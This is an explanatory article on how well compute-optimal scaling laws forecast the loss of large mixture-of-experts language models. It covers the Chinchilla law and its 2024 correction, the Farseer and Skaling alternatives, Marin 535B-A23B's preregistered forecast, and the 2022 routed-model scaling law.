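# How well compute-optimal scaling laws predict larger mixture-of-experts language models

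## Mixture-of-experts models and what a scaling-law forecast is

A scaling law is a formula that gives a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from quantities such as the model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. Researchers fit the formula to many small models and then use it to estimate how a much larger one will perform. They need the estimate in advance because a developer can typically afford to train a very large model only once, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues noted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).

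Much of the early work on scaling laws concerned dense models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, which passes each piece of text through only a small part of the network. Forecasting is harder for these models, partly because an MoE model's size can be measured by its total parameters or by the parameters it uses for each piece of text.

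### Loss, parameters and training compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over text kept out of training. A probability of one half contributes 0.69, one tenth contributes 2.30, and certainty contributes 0. A loss of 2.0 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens is about 13.5%.

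Losses can be compared only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) warned in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. A forecast therefore has to name the text on which the large model will be scored. Some papers use the training loss instead. Hoffmann and colleagues did so because their models had not yet gone through all the training text, so each batch effectively tested the model on new text.

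Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training compute is the count of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) spent on adjusting them, and a simple argument in Kaplan and colleagues links it to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, or 4N. The sum is 6N per token, so over the whole of training

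C ≈ 6ND.

This shortcut leaves out some smaller items, such as computation that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the shortcut with a detailed count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The detailed count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the shortcut's estimate.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer of a dense transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has many feed-forward networks side by side, called experts, and a small component called the router.

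A token arrives at the layer as a list of numbers, x. The router multiplies x by a table of learned weights and so produces one score per expert. It keeps the k highest scores and drops the others. Only those k experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a weight that comes from its score. Sebastian Raschka's *mixture of experts* gives the simplified formula

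MoE(x) = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the top k experts,

where Eᵢ is expert i and gᵢ is its weight. Two tokens in the same sentence can go to different experts.

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) describes an early version of this rule. The router adds a little random noise to the scores and sets every score outside the top k to minus infinity. When it converts the scores to weights, minus infinity becomes exactly zero, so the layer can skip the computation for those experts. If k is greater than one, the remaining weights still change smoothly with the scores, so ordinary training can improve the router along with the rest of the model.

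Marin 535B-A23B is a recent mixture-of-experts model. It is the largest model from Marin, a project run by the non-profit Open Athena to train language models in public, and it finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on November 5, 2026. Its router picks 8 of 384 experts for each token, and two further "shared" experts process every token (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). As the name indicates, the model has 535 billion total parameters, which include every expert, and 23 billion active parameters, the ones that process a given token. The active share of parameters is 4.3%, higher than the 2.1% of routed experts picked for each token, because the attention blocks and shared experts process every token.

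Training compute depends on the active parameter count. Six times 23 billion active parameters times 18 trillion training tokens gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and using the total count would overstate this 23-fold. But all the parameters take up memory. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, puts the memory needed to train a model this size at almost 8 tebibytes before temporary data, while each of the project's chips has 185 gibibytes. The Marin team first planned a model with 360 billion total parameters, then increased the total to 535 billion after finding a better way to spread the experts over many chips. The active count stayed at about 23 billion.

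Papers also differ in which parameters they count. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines active parameters as all those outside the experts plus those in the experts the router selects. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) leaves out the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers. Kaplan and colleagues also left it out and got cleaner trends, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues included it. The table can make up a big share of a small model but not of a large one, so this choice matters most among the small runs that determine the fit.

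### Power laws and the irreducible loss

In a power law, loss falls by the same factor each time size grows by the same factor:

L = a · x^(−α).

Taking logarithms gives log L = log a − α log x, which is a straight line with slope −α. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the small models therefore lie along a line, and the forecaster extends it to larger models. Kaplan and colleagues found α of about 0.076 for the parameter count of dense models, so each doubling of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase would multiply it by 0.84. The pattern held over six orders of magnitude in parameters, but they noted that the line would eventually have to flatten because the loss could not fall to zero.

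Text is partly unpredictable. Even an ideal model could not know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose next. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, therefore used a power law plus a constant:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α.

The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, and the term that shrinks is the reducible loss. L∞ can be interpreted as an estimate of the data's entropy, the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor, and the reducible loss as an estimate of the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could match the true distribution exactly.

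Because of the constant irreducible loss, a plot of loss against model size is curved on log-log axes. Suppose, for illustration, that the irreducible loss is 1.70, the smallest model's reducible loss is 1.00, and α is 0.3, so that every tenfold increase in size halves the reducible loss. Four models, each ten times larger than the last, then have losses of 2.70, 2.20, 1.95 and 1.83. A straight line through the first two points predicts 1.79 for the third model and 1.46 for the fourth. The forecast is too low by 8% at ten times the largest fitted size and by 20% at a hundred times, where it falls below the irreducible loss, which no model can do.

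Subtracting the constant makes the line straight again, but the forecaster has to estimate the constant from runs whose loss is still far above it. Henighan and colleagues could do this for images and video, but they could not get a meaningful estimate for language, even with results from GPT-3, the largest language model in their data. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues fit a constant for text, using a formula that adds two terms to the constant, one that falls as parameters increase and one that falls as tokens increase.

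*Effective Frontiers* (2026) offers one theory of why the reducible loss should follow a power law. In this theory, a few patterns in text are very common, many others are rare, and a model learns more of the rare ones with a larger training effort. If that is right, the slope depends on the text as well as on the model, so changing the training text between the small runs and the large one may change the line too.

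### The forecast as a procedure

The forecaster first trains several small models that vary in size, in training tokens or in both, using settings suited to each. A fitting routine then finds the constants that bring the chosen formula closest to the measured losses. The forecaster enters the large model's planned size and token count into the formula to predict its loss. The developer then trains the large model and compares its measured loss with the forecast. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of this literature, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) point out that researchers differ in the equation, the training setup and the fitting method they use, and that any of these choices can change the conclusion.

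The timing of a forecast also matters, because someone who already knows the result of the large run can choose, even unintentionally, a formula that happens to fit it. One safeguard is to test the forecast on a held-out run, which is a finished run left out of the fit. A preregistered forecast, published before the large run finishes, is stronger evidence. The Marin team makes its forecasts this way. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launked* (2026) says that the organisation published a predicted score on Paloma, a standard benchmark, while the model was still in training.

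Open Athena said that the team would keep improving the model during the run, and that the forecast was therefore a lower bound on performance. According to Dial, the team updated the mix of training text partway through and twice lengthened the passages the model reads. A gap between forecast and result would combine the scaling law's error with the effect of those changes.

### What "ten times larger" means

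The extrapolation factor is how many times larger the predicted run is than the largest fitted run, and it should be stated with the measure of size used. Open Athena's announcement describes the small runs as "300x smaller" than the large one without specifying the measure. If it is compute, the small runs used roughly 8 × 10²¹ operations, and if it is total parameters, they had about 1.8 billion parameters.

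For a dense model, the ambiguity is limited to parameters, tokens and compute, and a training rule can relate the three. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that extra compute is best used to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so under that rule a model with ten times the parameters gets ten times the tokens and needs a hundred times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of the extra compute into parameters. Under their rule, ten times the parameters takes only about 23 times the compute.

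An MoE model adds total parameters and the number of experts to the list, and a designer can change these almost independently of the rest. Before the 535B model, the Marin project had trained two smaller MoE models, one with 129 billion total parameters and another, named Snowball, with 67 billion. The table compares them with the 535B model, with compute calculated as six times active parameters times tokens.

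| | Snowball | 129B-A16B | 535B-A23B | Growth from Snowball | Growth from 129B-A16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 67 billion | 129 billion | 535 billion | 8× | 4× |
| Active parameters | 2 billion | 16 billion | 23 billion | 12× | 1.4× |
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 1 trillion | 18 trillion | 1.8× | 18× |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 21× | 26× |

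The two earlier models, Snowball and the 129B model, used nearly the same compute. Going from Snowball to the large model mostly adds parameters, while going from the 129B model to the large model mostly adds tokens. A scaling law could predict the result of one of these changes accurately and the other poorly.

No single parameter count fully captures a model's size for the purpose of predicting loss. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, reports that Snowball beat the project's older dense model, Marin 32B, on the tests published with that model. Snowball has one sixteenth as many active parameters as Marin 32B and twice as many total parameters. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) compares several formulas on models trained with the same number of tokens. The fit score was 0.641 for active parameters alone,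 0.926 for total parameters alone, and 0.983 for total parameters combined with sparsity, measured as the number of experts divided by the number that process each token. Because the token count was fixed, these scores don't show how model size and data trade off against each other.

### Three things a law may predict

The simplest forecast predicts the loss of one planned run, and its error is usually given as a percentage of the loss. These percentages look small because loss changes slowly with compute. With the compute exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found, a 1% difference in loss corresponds to about a 22% difference in compute, and to more as the curve nears its constant. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the 129B model's loss was within 1% of its preregistered value. That forecast was good, but an error within 1% of the loss could still correspond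 to a sizeable error in compute.

A scaling law may also predict how to split a fixed compute budget between model size and training tokens to get the lowest loss. Models that follow this split are compute-optimal. A law that predicts loss accurately may still get the split wrong, because at a fixed budget the curve of loss against model size is nearly flat around its minimum. A developer can choose a size somewhat off the best one with little increase in loss, but a small error in the measured losses can shift the estimated best size a long way. For MoE models, Tian and colleagues found that the optimal computation per token grows as compute to the power 0.51 and the optimal number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.49, so the two grow at nearly the same rate. At any given budget, their best MoE model did less computation per token than the best dense model and trained on more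 tokens.

The third prediction is the advantage of MoE over dense models, which Tian and colleagues define as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. A ratio of 2 means the MoE model needs half the compute. Estimating this ratio at a size nobody has trained requires extrapolating a curve for each kind of model. Because both curves are shallow, a small error in the height of either one causes a large error in the ratio. Savings in counted operations may also shrink on real hardware. For the 129B model, Hall gives a theoretical speedup of 6.7 times over the project's dense recipe and an actual speedup of 3.6 times.

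The advantage of mixture-of-experts models may change with scale, and researchers have disagreed about the direction. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Clark and colleagues found in 2022 that the gain from adding experts diminishes as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues objected that the analysis used a fixed number of training tokens and so may have underestimated the gain. Tian and colleagues, using more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters, found instead that the advantage grew with the compute budget. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers what such growth would mean for forecasts of AI progress. If a method helps little in small experiments but a lot in large runs, small experiments understate its value, and part of what looks like better algorithms is the effect of more compute.

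## The Chinchilla law and how precisely it is known

The most widely used scaling law for dense models comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used the losses to work out the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens. They then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, in roughly the proportions they recommended, and other researchers named the law after it. Later formulas for mixture-of-experts models extend this law. Its compute-optimal split has held up better than its loss predictions.

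### Three ways to find the best split

One method starts from training curves. The team trained each model size for four lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest. Each run gives a curve of loss against compute used. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, the team found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and the number of tokens it had seen. They then fitted a power law to these points.

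Another method holds compute fixed. The team chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations and trained models of many sizes at each. Larger models train on fewer tokens within the same budget, so the loss falls and then rises as model size increases. The team fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, took its lowest point as the best model size, and fitted a power law to the nine best sizes.

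The last method fits a single formula for the loss to the final results of all these runs and derives the best split from that formula.

| Method | Best model size grows as | Best token count grows as | Tokens for a 67-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 1.5 trillion |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 1.7 trillion |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 4.1 trillion |

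All three methods contradicted Kaplan and colleagues, who estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73. When the team repeated the fixed-budget method, the exponent for model size was 0.50 on web text and 0.53 on computer code. Although the three methods produced similar exponents, the last column shows that the formula gave more than twice as many tokens as the other methods for a model about the size of Chinchilla.

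### The formula and its optimum

The formula has five constants:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the extra loss of a model with only N parameters, however well trained. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants by comparing the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. They used a Huber penalty, which grows with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a large one, so a few outlying runs cannot dominate the fit. When they raised the error size at which the penalty switches from quadratic to linear, the formula followed the small runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs poorly. They estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

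The best split follows by calculus. Because C ≈ 6ND, a budget of C leaves D = C/(6N) tokens for a model with N parameters. Substituting this into the formula gives

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B · (6N/C)^β.

The loss is lowest where the slope of this curve is zero, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The left side measures how much the loss falls when the developer adds 1% more parameters, and the right side how much it falls with 1% more tokens. If one side were larger, moving some compute to it would lower the loss. Solving for N and D gives

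N_opt = G · (C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G) · (C/6)^b,

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half and the ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget. If α is larger, as in the published fit, tokens should grow faster than parameters. The solution does not depend on the irreducible loss E, so a law with the wrong E can forecast loss poorly at large scale and still recommend a good split between parameters and tokens.

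### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. For Gopher's compute, about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, their three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters. They trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts, and scored 67.6% on the exam benchmark MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher.

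Chinchilla had about 4 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and about 3 times as many tokens as the longest run. Its compute was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets. The team chose its size before training it, but they published the forecast and the result together, so the forecast was not preregistered. They predicted only that the smaller model would perform better. The paper gives no predicted loss for Chinchilla, so readers can't calculate the prediction error from it.

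Some of Chinchilla's advantage may have had other causes, because the team also changed the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters), the tokenizer and the mix of training text. Their own smaller experiments showed that the new optimiser lowered the loss. In a smaller but cleaner comparison, they used 10²¹ operations each to train a model of 2.8 billion parameters, close to their own recommendation, and one of 4.7 billion, close to that of Kaplan and colleagues, with the same batch size and learning rate. The smaller model finished with the lower loss, but that budget lay inside the range of the fit, so the result did not test extrapolation.

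The team also saw a sign that their power laws might not hold at larger scales. They divided the best points from the training curves into three groups by compute and fitted a line to each. The slopes differed, which suggested that the best models at high compute would be even smaller than the law predicted. Their forecasts did not account for this bend. They had only two large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, and none at intermediate scales, so they could not measure how far the bend continued.

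### The 2024 re-estimation

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the fitted formula using data recovered from a scatter plot in the original paper. Each point's position gives a model's size and compute, and its colour gives the loss. Because the plot was a vector graphic, they could read each point's exact position and colour. The scale had 256 colours, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01.

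They recovered 245 runs and set aside five that had unusually high losses and were trained on very few tokens for their size. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), which later reused the data, reports that the largest recovered run used about 1.3 × 10²² operations. Chinchilla used about 45 times as much compute as that run, so it was an extrapolation from this data.

The printed coefficients did not fit the recovered losses. A new fit of the same formula came closer for 90% of the runs. Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes, the larger of which was rounding. Comments in the original paper's source file gave β as 0.2849, while the printed value was 0.28. Because the formula raises the number of training tokens to this power, the rounding makes the data term 13% too large at 100 billion tokens.

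The other cause was an error in the original fitting code, which averaged the penalty over the runs instead of summing it. This made each measured improvement smaller, so the search routine stopped before it reached the best values. Hoffmann's team confirmed this.

The same fault made the original estimate look implausibly precise. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent a, while Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times wider from a fit to 240 runs. The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the narrower one would have needed about 50², or 2,500, times as many runs. That is 600,000, and the original team had probably done fewer than 500. They had estimated the interval by refitting the formula to random subsets of the data, but each refit had stopped close to its starting point, so the results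 hardly varied.

| | Printed in 2022 | 2022, unrounded | Corrected in 2024 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The correction removed the disagreement between the three methods. With the new coefficients, the best model size grows as C^0.51, and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The original coefficients had implied about 70. But for budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, the new fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

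Other researchers had already used the faulty version of the formula. In a post about the paper, Besiroglu and colleagues listed studies of the cost of serving models and the carbon footprint of training, a well-known essay on whether developers would run out of text, and several pieces of Epoch AI's own research. This work required a formula that covers any combination of model size and training tokens, but the other two methods describe only models with the best split.

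The model sizes in the original data were uncertain as well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the parameter counts from each model's published dimensions. The counts from a standard formula differed from the published ones for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and up to 15.2%. Refitting the law with the different counts did not change the coefficients significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

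They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number left the exponents almost unchanged, because a change in A could compensate. Adding the same number to every count changed the fit more. As the added number went from about −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48 and E from 1.57 to 1.90. A change of 40 million is nearly the size of the smallest model, which had 42 million parameters, but is negligible for a model with 16 billion. Whether the count includes the embedding table, which holds about 16 million of the smallest model's parameters, has a similar but smaller effect.

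### The two versions at larger scales

The table shows the losses that each set of coefficients predicts for three models, all trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The first is well inside the range of the fit, the second is Chinchilla, and the third has ten times Chinchilla's parameters and training tokens.

| | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
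|---|---|---|---|
| Printed in 2022 | 2.580 | 1.937 | 1.814 |
| 2022, unrounded | 2.531 | 1.921 | 1.806 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 2.530 | 1.974 | 1.886 |

For Chinchilla, the printed coefficients predict a loss 0.037 lower than the corrected ones do. The gap roughly doubles, to 0.072, for the model ten times larger. With the unrounded coefficients instead, the gap grows by half, from 0.053 to 0.080.

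The unrounded and corrected versions have very different constants but predict almost exactly the same loss at 1 billion parameters, so testing them only on models of around that size would give no reason to prefer either. The corrected version has a higher irreducible loss, and its data term is smaller and falls faster. These differences cancel in the small runs. At larger scales the data term becomes small in both versions, and the difference in irreducible loss, about 0.12, accounts for a growing share of the gap between their predictions.

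The comparison with Gopher could not have shown whether the printed or the corrected coefficients were right, because both correctly predict that Chinchilla has the lower loss. The printed coefficients predict a gap of 0.057, and the corrected ones predict 0.026.

The corrected version also depends on the decision to exclude the five unusual runs out of 245. When Besiroglu and colleagues kept them, E rose to 1.89 and β to 0.45. Their main conclusions still held, but with those coefficients the predicted loss for Chinchilla is about 2.01. Keeping the five runs therefore changes the forecast by about 0.04, roughly as much as the whole correction did.

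### What a 1% error means in compute

An error of 0.04 is only 2% of Chinchilla's loss, but it is equivalent to a much larger percentage error in compute, which we can calculate from the formula.

With the best split, the number of parameters grows as C^(β/(α + β)). The term A/N^α therefore falls as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β), and the data term falls at the same rate. The whole law then reduces to

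L = E + K · C^(−γ),

where K is a constant. With the corrected coefficients, γ is 0.178, so doubling the compute removes about 12% of the reducible loss.

A 1% error in Chinchilla's predicted loss is equivalent to an error of about a factor of two in compute, because only a small part of the loss is reducible. The predicted loss is 1.974, of which 0.157, or 8%, is reducible. A 1% error is about 0.020, or 12.6% of the reducible loss. Lowering the loss by that much takes 2.1 times the compute, because 2.1^(−0.178) is about 0.874. Raising it by that much corresponds to dividing the compute by 1.9. An error of 0.2% is 2.5% of the reducible loss, which is equivalent to about 15% of the compute.

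The exchange rate depends on how much reducible loss is left, so it gets worse as models grow:

| | Reducible share of the loss | Compute equivalent of a 1% error in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 28% | 22% |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 8% | a factor of 2 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 4% | a factor of 4 to 6 |

A law that predicts loss to within 1% at every scale therefore becomes less accurate in terms of compute as scale increases. The two versions of the Chinchilla law also differ more when the difference is measured in compute. According to the corrected version, reaching the loss that the printed coefficients predict for Chinchilla would take about 4.6 times Chinchilla's compute. For the model ten times larger, the printed coefficients predict a loss of 1.814, which no amount of compute could reach if the corrected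 version is right, because its irreducible loss is 1.817.

These conversions are only as accurate as the estimate of E, which has a standard error of 0.03, more than 1% of the loss. With the unrounded 2022 coefficients, more of Chinchilla's loss is reducible, and a 1% error is equivalent to a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8.

Mistakes in the split between parameters and tokens matter much less. For Chinchilla's compute, the optimum is 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens under the unrounded 2022 coefficients, and 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens under the corrected ones. Under the corrected law, choosing the first model over the second would raise the loss by only 0.003, equivalent to wasting about 13% of the compute.

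### Farseer and the challenge to the formula

The formula itself may be wrong, as well as the disputed constants. Its data term, B/D^β, does not contain the model size, so doubling the training tokens should lower the loss by the same amount for a model of 200 million parameters as for one of 20 billion. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, found that the reduction depends on model size. They trained about 1,000 dense models, which took roughly 3 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, and proposed a replacement formula called Farseer.

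They arranged their runs in a grid, with each model size and each token count about 1.4 times the one before. For each size, they calculated how much the loss fell from one token count to the next. This subtraction cancels every part of the loss that does not depend on the data. The remaining differences followed a power law in the number of tokens, but its exponent changed with the size of the model. Farseer therefore has the form

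L(N, D) = U(N) + V(N)/D^(p(N)),

where U, V and p are all functions of model size. In the fitted version, the exponent p falls from about 0.42 for a model of 200 million parameters to about 0.21 for one of 6.4 billion. The formula has nine constants to fit, against five for the Chinchilla law.

To test Farseer, Li and colleagues fitted it and the Chinchilla law to models of 0.2 to 6.4 billion parameters and predicted held-out runs outside the grid. They measured bits per character, which is proportional to the loss on a given text, so percentage errors are comparable with those for loss. Farseer's errors ranged from 0.26% to 0.72% and averaged 0.50%, while the Chinchilla law's averaged 2.68%. The largest held-out model had 25.1 billion parameters, and Farseer's prediction for it was off by 0.47%. The paper describes this model as more than ten times beyond the fitted range, but it has only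 about four times as many parameters as the largest fitted model.

Accuracy also depended heavily on how far Farseer extrapolated. Its error in predicting models of 6.4 billion parameters was 0.06% when it used models of up to 5.4 billion, but 0.6% when it used only models of up to 1.9 billion, even though the extrapolation factor was only 3.4.

Farseer is hard to fit with ordinary regression. Even from more than 30,000 starting points, regression gave errors about ten times larger than the team's own step-by-step procedure did. The published comparison used that procedure for Farseer and ordinary regression for the Chinchilla law, which did slightly better with regression.

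Videau and colleagues, at Meta, replied in August 2026. They agreed that model size and data interact, but proposed a simpler change to the Chinchilla law, with one extra constant, k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

They call this the Skaling law. If k is 1, it is the same as the Chinchilla law. If k is below 1, extra data helps a large model more than a small one. They fitted all three laws with the same optimiser, on the Farseer team's data and on their own grid.

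| Average error on held-out runs | Chinchilla | Farseer | Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer data, runs beyond the grid in both size and tokens | 2.46% | 2.43% | 2.31% |
| Farseer data, the most expensive runs at each ratio of tokens to parameters | 2.34% | 0.80% | 0.60% |
| Meta data, three runs with about ten times the compute of the largest in the grid | 5.17% | 3.98% | 0.70% |

In the first of these tests, Farseer's advantage over the Chinchilla law disappeared. This does not fully refute the original result, because the test was harder. Videau and colleagues had also held out the three largest model sizes in the grid, so the largest model in their fit had about 3.8 billion parameters, and they were extrapolating to a model 6 to 7 times larger, with 25 billion. Holding out runs also disturbs the even spacing that Farseer's own fitting procedure needs. The team tried that procedure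 too and got no significant improvement. In the second test, where the held-out runs were closer to the fitted ones, Farseer was about three times as accurate as the Chinchilla law.

The Meta result raises the most doubt about forecasting with the Chinchilla law, because a 5% error at ten times the compute is far larger than the differences between the 2022 and 2024 coefficients. But there were only three such runs, and the size of the problem varies between datasets. On the runs recovered from the original Chinchilla paper, k was 0.77, closer to 1 than on either main grid. When Videau and colleagues used those runs to predict the largest model among them, with 16.2 billion parameters, the Chinchilla law's error was 1.16% and the Skaling law's was 1.28%. They suggest that the teams' different learning rates and batch sizes may explain part of the variation between datasets.

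The laws also give different best splits at larger scales. Farseer predicts that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute, and Li and colleagues point out that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 use high ratios. That is weak evidence, since developers also choose high ratios to get smaller models that are cheaper to run. Videau and colleagues estimated the best split directly from the slopes of the Farseer data, without assuming any of the three formulas, and found that the ratio fell as compute rose. Extended to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 5,000 times the largest run in the grid, their estimates give 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla law fitted to the same data gives about 380. On Meta's own grid, however, the Skaling law gives a ratio that rises with compute.

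Changing the formula also changes the estimate of the irreducible loss, E. For the original Chinchilla runs, Videau and colleagues got an E of 1.91 with the Chinchilla law and 1.85 with the Skaling law. For the Farseer data, they got 0.45 and 0.03. None of their runs were large enough for the loss to level off, so a slowly falling term and a constant fit the data about equally well. They therefore do not take the 0.03 to mean that loss could fall almost to zero.

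## The 2022 law for routed models and its forecast of shrinking gains

The Chinchilla law has no term for experts, so it cannot predict how much a model would gain from having 64 experts in a layer instead of one. Another DeepMind team, which also included Hoffmann, had published a law that could do this earlier in 2022. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas et al., 2022) expressed loss as a function of the active parameter count and the number of experts. The formula fitted the team's models well. Extrapolated to larger models, it predicted that the gain from adding experts would shrink as models grew and disappear between 83 billion and 937 billion active parameters, depending on the routing method.

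### The 168 models

Six of the models were dense, with 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters. For each size, the team built nine versions with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 experts, and trained every version with three routing methods, for a total of 162 routed models.

In the routed models, every second feed-forward layer had experts. Each expert was as large as the feed-forward network it replaced, and each token went to only one expert per layer. A routed model therefore had almost the same number of active parameters as the dense model it was based on, however many experts it had. Its total parameter count grew roughly in proportion to the number of experts, up to about 200 billion.

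The three routing methods work quite differently:

- S-BASE adds a balancing step to the usual learned router. The router's scores alone might send most tokens to a few popular experts, so this step adjusts them until each expert receives about the same number of tokens.
- RL-R trains the router by reinforcement learning. Choosing an expert is the action, and the reward is the probability that the model then gives to the correct next token.
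- HASH has no learned router. Every token in the vocabulary has an ID number, and the remainder after dividing this number by the number of experts determines the expert. The same token always goes to the same expert, whatever the context.

All 168 models trained on 130 billion tokens, regardless of size. Most of the later dispute about the forecast concerns this choice.

### Building the law in three steps

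Clark and colleagues started from the dense power law of Kaplan and colleagues, written in logarithms:

log L = a log N + d.

Here N is the number of active parameters, and all logarithms are base 10. The team's dense models gave an exponent of 0.078, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076.

The simplest way to add experts is to assume a second power law, independent of the first:

log L = a log N + b log E + d.

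In this formula E is the number of experts, not the irreducible loss as in the Chinchilla law. With one expert, log E is zero and the formula reduces to the dense law. The coefficient b is negative, so adding experts lowers the loss, and each doubling lowers it by the same percentage whatever the model's size.

The measurements contradicted that last assumption. When the team fitted b separately at each model size, b moved steadily towards zero as the models grew. For S-BASE, it went from −0.035 at 15 million parameters to −0.019 at 1.3 billion. Doubling the number of experts therefore reduced the loss by 2.4% in the smallest model but by only 1.3% in the largest. The other two methods showed the same pattern. The formula with separate power laws predicted too low a loss for large models with many experts, and some of its predictions were off by more than 0.2.

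Because b changed roughly in a straight line with log N, the team added a term that multiplies the two logarithms:

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d.

The effect of experts now has the slope b + c log N, which depends on the model size N. A positive c means the benefit shrinks as the model grows. c was positive for all three routing methods and smallest for S-BASE. Clark and colleagues suggested that future work look for a routing method with c close to zero.

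The last step deals with very small and very large numbers of experts. At the low end, routing has fixed costs, such as interference from the extra training objective that balances the experts, so the first few experts help less than a power law would suggest. At the high end, the router may work less well, and the gains level off. The team therefore replaced E with an adjusted number, Ê:

1/Ê = 1/(E − 1 + (1/E_start − 1/E_max)^(−1)) + 1/E_max.

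With one expert, Ê equals E_start. As the number of experts grows without limit, Ê approaches E_max. For S-BASE these constants are about 1.8 and 314, so 64 experts count as 54 and 512 experts count as only 195. The complete law has six constants:

log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d.

| | a | b | c | d | E_start | E_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-BASE | −0.082 | −0.108 | 0.009 | 1.104 | 1.847 | 314 |
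| RL-R | −0.083 | −0.126 | 0.012 | 1.111 | 1.880 | 470 |
| HASH | −0.087 | −0.136 | 0.012 | 1.157 | 4.175 | 478 |

To compare the versions of the law, the team left out one run at a time, refitted each version to the remaining runs and predicted the omitted run's loss. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the logarithm of the loss.

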